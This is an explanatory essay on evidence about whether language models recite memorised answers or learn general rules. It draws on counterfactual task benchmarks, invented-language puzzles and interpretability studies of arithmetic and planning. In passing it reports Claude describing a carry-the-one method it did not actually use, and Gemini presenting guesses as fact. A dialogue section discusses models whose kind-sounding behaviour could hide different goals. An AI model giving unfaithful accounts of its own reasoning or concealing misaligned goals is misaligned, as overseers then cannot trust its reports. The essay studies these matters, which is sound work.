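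GPT-4o, a model without this special training, did better than GPT-4 on rare shifts but still depended on likely words. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, report how often it decoded a text perfectly:

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu blame contamination, and suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how some English words look in Caesar's cipher. That might explain the first column, but GPT-4o also did much worse on nonsense words at shifts of 6 and 9, which are rarer online. A preference for likely words would explain all three columns. In another version of the test, GPT-4o had to write out which letter stood for which before giving its answer. Its lists were always correct, but at a shift of 9 only 2 per cent of its answers were correct.

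Evidence on newer models is patchy. *CipherBank* (2025), which includes the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, found that all the models it tested made many mistakes with names in two of its ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so a model that relies on guessing should struggle with them in particular. *Rashid* (2026), which uses ciphers to disguise whole languages, found that GPT-5.1 could not undo an unknown letter-for-letter cipher when it did not know the language either. That is a much harder problem, because the model is not told the rule. Neither paper compares common shifts with rare ones. Reasoning models had closed the gap between the two on easy examples by 2024, but whether it persists on hard examples for 2026 models has not been measured.

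### School mathematics with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics word problems. It is public, so a model may have been trained on the questions. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to address this with a test called GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 new versions of each. For example, "Mina buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5" might become "Omar buys 7 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 9". The answer changes from 19 to 47, but the steps are the same.

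The 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did worse on the new versions, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models could not really reason. In another version of the test, adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dispute the main result. They reran the test with new names and numbers on 20 of the models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. A problem that is hard for a model in one version tends to be hard in the others, so 50 versions are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. After allowing for this, they found a statistically significant change in only 8 of the 20 models.

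They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers. When they allowed for this as well, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. One small model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write a program to do the calculations, so its trouble was probably with arithmetic. For two of the models, the only explanation the researchers could find was that the models had learned the patterns of the original questions.

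This is a good reason to doubt that all 25 models were reciting. The other 12 of the 20 may still have been affected, since a modest drop is hard to detect with only 100 original problems.

GSM1k, another test from 2024, uses newly written problems in the style of GSM8K instead of templates. A model that had learned only the published questions should therefore do worse on it than on GSM8K. Some models did, and Musawi and Lu cite this kind of result as evidence of contamination.

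Stronger models now mostly do as well on school problems with simple changes as on the originals. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The stronger models it tested largely handled changes of format and wording, and only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, did drastically worse when the problems contained distracting material.

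GSM-Symbolic was designed to get round contamination, but it is now public too, so its questions can also end up in training data. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026) used it to test Claude Haiku 4.5 and warns that the questions may have been in that model's training data.

Models can still do worse on harder problems when the wording or symbols change. According to *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 lost between 1.8 and 9.4 percentage points when researchers changed the variables and symbols in scientific questions. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes a competition mathematics problem that GPT-5.2 solved every time in its original wording, but only 60 per cent of the time after rephrasing. The organisers chose this problem to illustrate a failure, so it does not show how common such failures are.

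Typing errors can also lower scores. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), they reduced GPT-5.4's score in its thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest loss among the leading models tested. This is weak evidence about whether the model has learned the rules of arithmetic, because someone who misreads a badly typed question may still be good at arithmetic.

### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

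In one type of letter puzzle, "abcd" changes to "abce", and the solver has to change "ijkl" in the same way. Most people answer "ijkm", because the last letter moves forward by one. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than university students on most puzzles of this type, and concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and models the same puzzles with altered alphabets. Suppose "e" and "m" swap places, so that the alphabet begins a, b, c, d, m, f. If "abcd" changes to "abcm", then "ijkl" should change to "ijke". Someone who answers "ijkm" is using the ordinary alphabet. In other versions, the researchers scrambled up to 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols.

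On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse when the alphabet changed. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75 per cent and GPT-4 45 per cent. As in Wu and colleagues' study, the models could usually name the next letter in the new alphabet when asked directly. But people too did markedly worse with symbols than with letters when a puzzle needed one more step of abstraction.

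Lewis and Mitchell then tried grids of digits with one square missing. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models. The missing square had always been at the bottom right. When they moved it, GPT-4's score fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's scores did not fall. It is hard to see why moving the missing square would make the pattern harder to find, so this is better evidence that GPT-4 depended on a familiar layout than the scrambled-alphabet results were.

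In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an earlier version of the letter-string criticism. They argued that problems in a scrambled alphabet require careful counting to work out each letter's position, and that language models of the time were bad at counting. When they gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code, it used code to look up the letters' positions without being told to, and its overall accuracy became about the same as people's.

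This reply is persuasive about one part of the task. The code only found positions, so GPT-4 must have worked out for itself what had changed in the example and how to apply it. But people managed without code, and Webb and colleagues admit that GPT-4's solution was not human-like. They also tested the version with code on only 120 puzzles.

The newest study, *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026), uses the same scrambled alphabet as Webb and colleagues. It tested five models on 1,200 puzzles each. In half of the puzzles the relevant letters were neighbours in the scrambled alphabet, and in the other half they were two places apart.

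| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb and colleagues' experiment scored 51.5 per cent on the harder half, and four of the five models did better. But some models that did well overall had surprising weaknesses. For example, Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3 per cent of the sequences with a wrong letter when the letters were two places apart.

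Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, so they did not measure how much scrambling lowers scores. The effect on GPT-5.4 must be small, because even if it scored 100 per cent with the ordinary alphabet, scrambling would have lowered its score by less than one point on the easier half and less than three on the harder half. For the other models, these results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the scrambling. The puzzles have also been online since 2024, and testing GPT-5.4 with a new scrambled alphabet would show whether its success depends on having seen this one.

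### Why a lower score is ambiguous

People also find altered tasks difficult. A guitarist whose instrument has two strings tuned differently will play slowly and hit wrong notes, but nobody would conclude that the guitarist had only memorised finger positions. Wu and colleagues did not test people on their altered tasks. They accept that people might do worse on them with limited time, but expect that people could solve them with enough time to think and correct themselves.

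A fair comparison should therefore give models time to think as well. Extra reasoning seems to have helped o1-preview close the gap on rare tasks, and its longer reasoning resembles the guitarist's slower playing. Long and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 89.3 per cent on the easier letter strings at low reasoning effort, about ten points lower than at high effort. If they had tested only at low effort, they would have underestimated the model's ability.

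The altered task may also be harder than the original. In the base-9 example, the answer has three digits, compared with two in base 10. Wu and colleagues also asked for notes from well-known tunes in unusual keys. Someone who remembers "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in C major has to recall the note and then take the extra step of moving it to the new key, as many musicians do.

An extra step can lower a score considerably. Suppose a baker makes 30 loaves, sells 20, gives some away and has 4 left. How many would be left if the baker had made 40? The solver must work out that the baker gave away 6 before calculating that 14 would be left. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compares problems that have a hidden quantity like this with problems that change a quantity but hide none. GPT-4o solved 68.6 per cent of the problems with a hidden quantity and 93.1 per cent of those without one. Wu and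 colleagues' change of base hides nothing, so GPT-4's trouble with it did not come from having to work out a hidden quantity.

The best way to separate familiarity from difficulty is to compare two altered tasks that are equally hard but not equally common. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses shift ciphers because the number of steps in a shift varies separately from how often that shift appears online. GPT-4 did far worse with a shift of 2 than with a shift of 13, the opposite of what would be expected if difficulty were what mattered. The results for compass directions point the same way, since swapping east and west is no harder than swapping north and south. These comparisons are strong evidence that GPT-4's skills depended partly on how often it had seen a task, as the improvisation view predicts.

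A high score on an altered task may overstate a model's ability to generalise, because the model may have practised that task in training. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure how rare an altered task is in the training data, and developers can add more examples of it after researchers publish a test. This is one reason for using disguised language puzzles, or the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, whose designers try to make each one new. A model that adds correctly in base 9 may have learned to add in any base, or may just have had a lot of practice in base 9. Testing it in base 13 or base 17 would help show which.

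## How models handle languages they have not been trained on

Training a model on a language with hardly any written text, or one a researcher has just invented, would be much harder than training it on sums in base 9. Such languages also test the comparison with Okada almost literally. A model that only recites should fail in them, while one that can work out rules should make some progress from a few translated sentences.

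### Puzzles in disguised languages

School pupils learn rules in this way at linguistics olympiads. A typical puzzle gives them some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language, with English translations, and asks them to translate a few more. But a model may already know the language, so *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) respells the foreign words in 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. It also removes the name of each language and any unnecessary clues about where people speak it.

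Here is a similar puzzle. In Language X, *ot* means "house" and *otzud* means "homeless", while *luk* means "tongue" and *lukzud* means "tongueless". *Vek* means "arm" and *vekzid* means "armless", while *sid* means "salt" and *sidzid* means "saltless". If *sok* means "wire", what is the word for "wireless"?

The ending is *-zud* when the last vowel before it is *o* or *u*, and *-zid* when it is *e* or *i*, so the answer is *sokzud*. Language X is Turkish in disguise:

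| English | Turkish | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| house, homeless | ev, evsiz | ot, otzud |
| tongue, tongueless | dil, dilsiz | luk, lukzud |
| arm, armless | kol, kolsuz | vek, vekzid |
| salt, saltless | tuz, tuzsuz | sid, sidzid |
| wire, wireless | tel, telsiz | sok, sokzud |

A Turkish speaker could write *telsiz* without thinking about any rule, but would have to work out *sokzud* like everybody else.

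The new spelling must preserve the pattern that the puzzle depends on. Turkish speakers round their lips for *o* and *u* but not for *e* and *i*, and the vowel in the ending matches the one before it. The disguise above swaps *e* with *o* and *i* with *u*, so each pair stays together. If it swapped only *e* and *o*, one ending would follow *o* and *i* and the other *e* and *u*, and the pattern would be harder to spot. Khouja and colleagues avoided this problem by writing separate respelling rules for every puzzle. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample of the respelled puzzles and found that the same steps still solved them.

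The best models got about 59 per cent of the answers right when the puzzles used the original spelling and 48 per cent when the spelling was disguised. GPT-5 scored highest on the disguised puzzles, with 81 per cent at the easiest level and about 31 per cent at the hardest.

The models had evidently been using what they had learned about the real languages. Scores fell by nearly 60 points on the Japanese, Finnish and Italian puzzles, and the drop on hard puzzles was generally larger for languages with more speakers. Scores also fell on five new puzzles that the olympiad had not yet put online, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet going from 25 to 20 per cent, so contamination is not the whole explanation. GPT-4o got 8 per cent of the original questions right when the researchers removed the information needed to solve them. For example, it could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh because it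 had already learned Welsh.

The 48 per cent score matters more for the recitation view than the drop does, because the models cannot have stored answers in spellings that did not exist before. The score is also better than it looks, because people find such puzzles hard. Khouja and colleagues gave six puzzles meant for children aged 10 to 14 to 172 adults with degrees who spoke only English. The adults averaged 22 per cent on the original versions and 16 per cent on the disguised ones. The strange spelling therefore seems to make the puzzles a little harder for people too, and reasoning models lost about as much as people did on these six.

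The models were not consistent, though. GPT-5's score falls to 29 per cent if only the worst version of each question counts. Some of that fall is chance, since anyone who makes occasional slips will score lower on the worst of several attempts. But the spelling should not much affect the score of a solver who had firmly grasped the rule.

The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and models released in 2026 may well do better. Extra reasoning helps, since o3-mini scored 13 per cent at its low reasoning setting and 31 per cent at its high one.

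### Translating Kalamang from one book

A whole language has far more rules than an olympiad puzzle. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tried to teach models Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea that linguists had only recently documented. They put a grammar book into the prompt, and the models could then translate some simple sentences. This looked like evidence that a model could read about a language's rules and apply them.

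The book also contains more than a thousand Kalamang sentences with English translations. In *bal se sorat na*, "the dog ate the fish", the ending *-at* marks the fish as the thing eaten and the verb *na* comes last. A reader could learn both facts from the book's explanations or by comparing several such sentences. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the examples from the explanations and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the letters and words of a translation match those of a correct one.

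| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word notes | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the examples, although they make up less than a fifth of the book. Gemini did better with the explanations alone than with no material, but better still with a plain word list, scoring 29.1 and 27.9. The explanations may have helped mainly because they mention Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues found similar results for Nepali and Guarani.

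This counts against the idea that Gemini read the rules and followed them, though it may still have picked up some rules from the examples, as children do. The book was also a poor textbook, because its author wrote it for linguists. When Gemini had to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, the examples and a standardised list of grammatical features, such as word order, helped it more than the whole book did. So it could make some use of grammar in a convenient form. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model even in 2024, and a current model might get more out of the explanations.

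People were better at this kind of task at the time. In *Hire a Linguist!* (2024), one of the researchers, who knew no Manchu, spent up to two hours translating 35 Manchu sentences and scored 20.3 on another 100-point scale. A model with a grammar and a dictionary scored 9.1, and a model with only a few examples scored 0.8. The sample was small, with one person and 35 sentences, but the gap was large.

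### Following rules and finding them

The opposite approach is to supply rules and no examples. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described fictional languages to several models in plain English. The languages combined features that are rare or absent in real languages, so the output that looked most familiar was often wrong. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Other attempts were poor, and the researchers set out to show only that models can do this, not that they do it reliably.

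That refutes the claim that models only follow surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. Zimmerman and colleagues say that people often take the phrase "stochastic parrots" to imply this. Bender could accept that a model follows a new rule and still deny that it understands the sentences it produces.

*Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023) tested a different skill, finding a rule. The model had to describe the sound patterns of 30 invented languages from 40 made-up words each. In one language, with words such as *affo*, *amessi* and *pozzija*, sounds like *f*, *s* and *z* double between two vowels. The model had to say which sounds change, what they change into and where the change happens.

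In the 2025 version of the study, o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, correctly stated where the change happens in 63 per cent of the languages. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 each did so in less than 14 per cent. GPT-4's answer was that the doubling came before unstressed vowels, although the list did not show stress. Llama 3.1's was that it came before any vowel, but the *h* in *hao* comes before a vowel and stays single. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 did about as well as o1 on the other two parts of the question, which were easier to guess because the prompt had already listed the sounds to look at.

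Beguš and colleagues also asked the models to analyse 90 new English sentences. "Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that Eliza wanted somebody expelled or that she wanted a plaster cast removed. Only o1 drew diagrams that showed both structures properly. It also correctly added another clause inside the sentence "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", so that the prose was by a philosopher whom Nietzsche admired. Hardly anyone writes sentences like this, so o1 is unlikely to have copied the structure from a similar one.

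The model o1 drew correct diagrams for 93 per cent of one kind of sentence but only 63 per cent of the ambiguous ones, so Jason Pohl is generous when he writes, for the University of California, that chatbots can now analyse sentences "like a trained linguist". These results are also weaker evidence of generalisation than those from the invented languages, because o1 had learned from a great deal of English and probably from many linguistics textbooks.

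### Text with the content words replaced

Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" begins with "slithy toves" that "gyre and gimble in the wabe". Readers can tell that toves are things and that gimbling is something they do, because Carroll kept the grammar of English. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) did the same to ordinary texts. They replaced most nouns, verbs and other content words with random nonsense, kept small words, word endings and numbers, and asked models to restore the English.

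One test used an article about American football published the same day, so it cannot have been in the training data of the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the text, a player had "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini correctly translated this as 88 receptions for 884 yards, presumably because the numbers and the phrasing suggest football. It got the team wrong, writing "Eagles" for "Dolphins". More seriously, it turned seven years of "relative mediocrity" into seasons of "steady growth". The grammar fits either phrase, so Gemini had to guess, and it chose a phrase that sports writers often use.

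*The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026) measured this on 150 passages with GPT-5.1. A separate program scored how close each translation was in meaning to the original. The average score was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for a random passage of the same kind. GPT-5.1 recovered a passage from *Great Expectations* almost perfectly, including the surname Pirrip, which it must have memorised.

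However, memory of the passage itself was not necessary. On nine pairs of texts about the same topics, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.69 for texts that had been in the training data and 0.61 for unpublished student essays. The difference was not statistically reliable, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a real difference. One essay scored 0.92, while a Wikipedia extract on the same topic scored 0.54.

That essay was about a film, and the translation correctly named its main character as Chow, although the disguised text called him "Wourge Phrear-gwurr". The model could not have worked out that name from grammar, so it had probably recognised the film from its plot, even though it had not seen the essay before.

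Replacing every content word with "BLANK" made the results more variable but did not lower the average. People find such texts almost unreadable, so the models' ability seems superhuman, though people can do something similar with easier material. In an earlier experiment, 38 per cent of participants who had heard or read one long children's story in nonsense words chose the right meaning for "stronk" (an insect), compared with none of those who had not heard or read the story.

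Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that matching patterns is part of real intelligence rather than an alternative to it. This is reasonable if the patterns are as abstract as these. The mistake about "steady growth" still fits the improvisation view well, because Gemini filled a gap with something plausible and didn't mark it as a guess.

The text adventure *The Gostak* requires players to use new words, not just fill gaps. Its commands and descriptions combine English grammar with an invented vocabulary. When the program can't process what a player types, it displays "That's not a dape I recognise", so the player can infer that a dape is a command. Models without web access could not define the game's words at first, but they arrived at roughly correct meanings after playing for a while. Playing the game is more like the actress dropping the script than any translation exercise is, because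 the model has to reply and then learn from what happens.

### What models bring from other languages

The puzzles came with English translations, the nonsense texts kept English grammar, and the fictional languages came with instructions in English. The results therefore show what a model can do with a new language once it has a connection to one it already knows. They do not settle Bender's case of the reader in the Thai library, who has only Thai text.

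The models have also learned a lot about how languages work in general. Somebody who has studied Finnish or Hungarian, in which endings also change to match the vowels before them, would solve the Turkish puzzle quickly. A model could do the same even if it had never been trained on Turkish. That would be generalisation, but from many similar cases, and the improvisation view allows for it.

If models depend heavily on such similarities, they should do worse as languages become less familiar. Khouja and colleagues cite research from 2025 which found that models have more trouble with languages that are less like English and with languages that have complicated word structure. They also give an example of their own from Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, in which "iguana" is *kahma* and "your iguana", said to several people, is *kahmanama*, with *-mana-* in the middle of the word. Claude Opus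 4.1 answered *kahmana*, as though "your" were marked by an ending. English-speaking students would probably make the same mistake, so it does not distinguish the model from human learners.

Rules that real languages rarely or never have are a stricter test. Beguš and colleagues included several that linguists consider unnatural, such as doubling *f*, *s* and *z* between vowels. o1 found that rule, so it was not just picking the most common sound change that roughly fitted the words. It probably still relied on knowing what a vowel is and that neighbouring sounds often affect each other, but a human linguist would start from the same knowledge.

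## What has been found inside the models

The tests described so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Two models could get the same scores, one by looking up answers and the other by working them out. Researchers can sometimes tell which a model is doing by examining the activity inside the network and changing parts of it. Their results bear on a dispute about whether a system has to carry out a process to imitate its results.

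### Predicting drunks and predicting sums

Yudkowsky and Soares think it does not. They illustrate this with an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar without getting drunk herself. Suppose somebody keeps adjusting her brain to improve her predictions. An adjustment that made her drunk would muddle her thinking, and she might confuse what Alice would say with what Carol would say. Her predictions would get worse, so the adjustment would not last.

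People often predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works because human brains are alike. A language model starts out with nothing in common with the people whose words it predicts, so it has no such shortcut. They say that training a model to predict people is not a reason to expect it to have anything like a human mental state, though they do not claim that no machine could have one.

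Zack Davis had already objected to an earlier version of the comparison in a 2024 dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*. Simplicia, who is hopeful about training, asks Doomimir, who expects it to end in disaster, why the same reasoning wouldn't show that a network can predict the answers to addition problems without doing addition. That conclusion would be false, because researchers have examined the internals of such networks and found that they do add.

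Doomimir answers that drunkenness is separate from the knowledge needed to predict a drunk, so the actress can do without it. Addition is different, because "there's nothing besides the knowledge to not implement". The answer is reasonable, but it limits the comparison. If an actress playing an accountant gave the right total for any list of numbers the audience called out, nobody would say she was only pretending to add. So the comparison gives no reason to think a model's skills are a pretence.

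The dispute about motives is harder to settle. Simplicia argues that if training can produce the intended behaviour in arithmetic, and apparently in writing and pictures too, it might also do so for kindness. Doomimir replies that arithmetic has one consistent solution, whereas many different inner workings could produce the same kind-sounding words and then behave differently elsewhere. They discuss a program that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each video game level. When the coin was somewhere else, the program still went right. Simplicia points out that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels is enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted the failure. He also compares a well-behaved model to a con man who pays back five dollars so he can borrow more.

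The doorbell interrupts the dialogue before either character is persuaded. Studies of arithmetic cannot settle their disagreement about motives, but they can show whether a network that gives correct sums is looking up memorised answers or using a method.

### How a small network learns to add on a clock

The clock arithmetic that Song and Ye used for division also works for addition. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Modulo 113, 55 plus 71 is 13.

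Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of a table of such calculations and tested them on the rest. Every number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. The networks could learn how the numbers were related only from the calculations.

In one experiment, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000. After nearly a million steps, it got almost all of the unseen examples right too. Somebody who had stopped training at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

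The networks did not always generalise. When the task was to calculate $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, they memorised the examples but never generalised in the time allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table to learn from. So the same kind of network, trained in the same way, can learn a general method for one task and only memorise the answers for another.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer does addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,800. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other 8,900 or so. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its score on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

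The network adds by rotation. On a 12-hour clock each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines two numbers with the rule that students learn in trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

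It then gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer scores 1, since the angle is zero, but its neighbours score almost as much. The network gets round this by using several hands that turn at different speeds and adding up their scores. Here is how that works for 9 plus 5 with two hands, one moving 30 degrees for each hour and the other 150:

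| Possible answer | Slow hand | Fast hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With the slow hand alone, 2 scores only 0.13 higher than 1 and 3. With both hands, it scores a whole point higher than the next-best answers. On a dial of 113 numbers, a single hand would give the best wrong answer 0.998 and the right answer 1, so extra hands matter much more there, and Nanda and colleagues' network used five.

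They checked this account by interfering with the network. Deleting any one of the five hands from its output made its predictions markedly worse, while deleting everything except the five made them better. They also replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons with values calculated from simple formulas based on the hands, and its accuracy did not change. A table of stored answers seems unlikely to pass these checks.

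The checks also showed what happened during the long delay. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network relied on stored answers and did not use the five hands. Between then and pass 9,400, the rotation method developed steadily, although scores on unseen sums hardly changed. The network then lost its stored answers, and those scores jumped. This resembles an actor who spends years learning French while still reciting his script, so that nobody notices he has learned it until he forgets the script.

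Weight decay, a common part of training that keeps shrinking a network's weights, drove the change. The rotation method needs smaller weights than the stored answers do, so weight decay pushes a network towards it. Without weight decay or something similar, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise on this task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes later work that treats the process as a competition between a memorising part and a generalising part of the network. This account correctly predicted that a network could also lose its ability to generalise, a change researchers call "ungrokking".

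Simplicia describes another method that networks find besides rotation (the "Clock" algorithm above). *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls it the "Pizza" algorithm. If two hours add up to 6 on a clock face, such as 2 and 4, 1 and 5, or 8 and 10, their midpoint always lies on the line from 3 to 9. A network can therefore find the sum from the line that the midpoint falls on. If the two numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross, and the network uses a second circle with the numbers in a different order. Networks can therefore solve a problem with one right answer in several ways, which slightly weakens Simplicia's argument that the training data determines what a network learns.

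*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the change in Nanda and colleagues' network as a move from rote memorisation to principled understanding. The change is at least a move to a principle, whether or not it amounts to understanding. Hector Levesque would presumably say that the network, like the man with the pamphlet in his example, does add, even without understanding that the symbols are numbers.

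The delay itself may not be important. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. The clean result is harder to carry over to language models. A language model has to use its weights for everything from recipes to tax law, while Nanda and colleagues' network only did addition and was trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times.

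### How large language models do arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four ordinary language models, including two versions of Llama 3, do arithmetic. They found that the models relied on what they call a "bag of heuristics", a large number of rough rules that each apply to some sums, rather than a table of answers or a general procedure.

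Suppose the smaller Llama 3 model has to calculate 226 − 68. One neuron responds strongly to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range a little more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron is enough to pick out the answer, but their effects add up and make 158 the most likely.

About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a rule that a person would recognise. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that fitted the rule fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points. Part of the reason it did not fall further is that other rules still favoured the right answer.

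The smaller Llama 3 model had plenty of room to memorise these sums, since each number was below about 1,000 and only around half a million additions have a total in that range. So, as with Song and Ye's networks, lack of storage cannot be the whole reason it used rules instead. When the rules produced a wrong answer, just as many of them applied as when they produced a right one, but together they gave the correct answer too little support. The improvisation view predicts this kind of mechanism, with many partial patterns that usually work.

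The researchers also followed one model, Pythia, through its training. The rules appeared early and built up gradually. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method or were being replaced by a better one, whereas the small network discarded its table.

How the models read numbers may explain part of the difference. Llama 3 receives 226 as a single symbol, so it cannot simply start with the last digit as a child does. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model reading one digit at a time might work differently. *Clustering and Alignment* mentions a study by Quirke and Barez in which transformers trained on long additions split the task into a separate stream for each digit.

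In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more readable copy of part of the model, with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers that end in 5. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others, and tested their conclusions by changing the activity of the original model.

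Researchers found that Claude uses two routes at once to add 36 and 59. One gives a rough total, "near 92". The other gives the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but they found no such procedure inside the model.

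Yudkowsky and Soares's actress is a good description of this reply, because Claude gave the explanation a person would give without having added the way a person does. But Claude had still calculated the sum correctly, so a model can add by its own method even when it repeats a human account of adding.

Claude also used the feature for 6 and 9 in text that wasn't written as a sum. The feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active when Claude had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's answer changed to 1998.

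This supports the rule-learning view, because the model uses one small procedure in cases that look nothing alike. The last-digit rule is also exact, unlike the estimate of the total. Claude's arithmetic seems to mix reliable parts with rough ones, and whether it works on an unfamiliar sum probably depends on which parts the sum requires.

### Rhymes, capitals and opposites

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a first line to rhyme with, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a language model writes one token at a time, they expected Claude to choose "rabbit" only on reaching the end of the line, like an improviser who starts a line without knowing how it will end and has to find a rhyme when she gets there.

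Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line of a poem, and they influenced the words leading up to the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time, even though it would not have chosen that word itself.

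The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or Claude may not always plan. The planning they did find still rules out a simple version of the improvisation view, in which a model only ever continues from the last word. It fits well with the account by Shanahan and his colleagues, in which a model keeps several possibilities open and narrows them down. Claude represented two possible endings for the carrot poem in advance, which is more preparation than the game of twenty questions requires.

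In another experiment, Claude had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an intermediate step for Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was both recalling a memorised connection and working out the answer through Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Most of the important features were the same in all three languages, and separate features tracked which language to use. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages.

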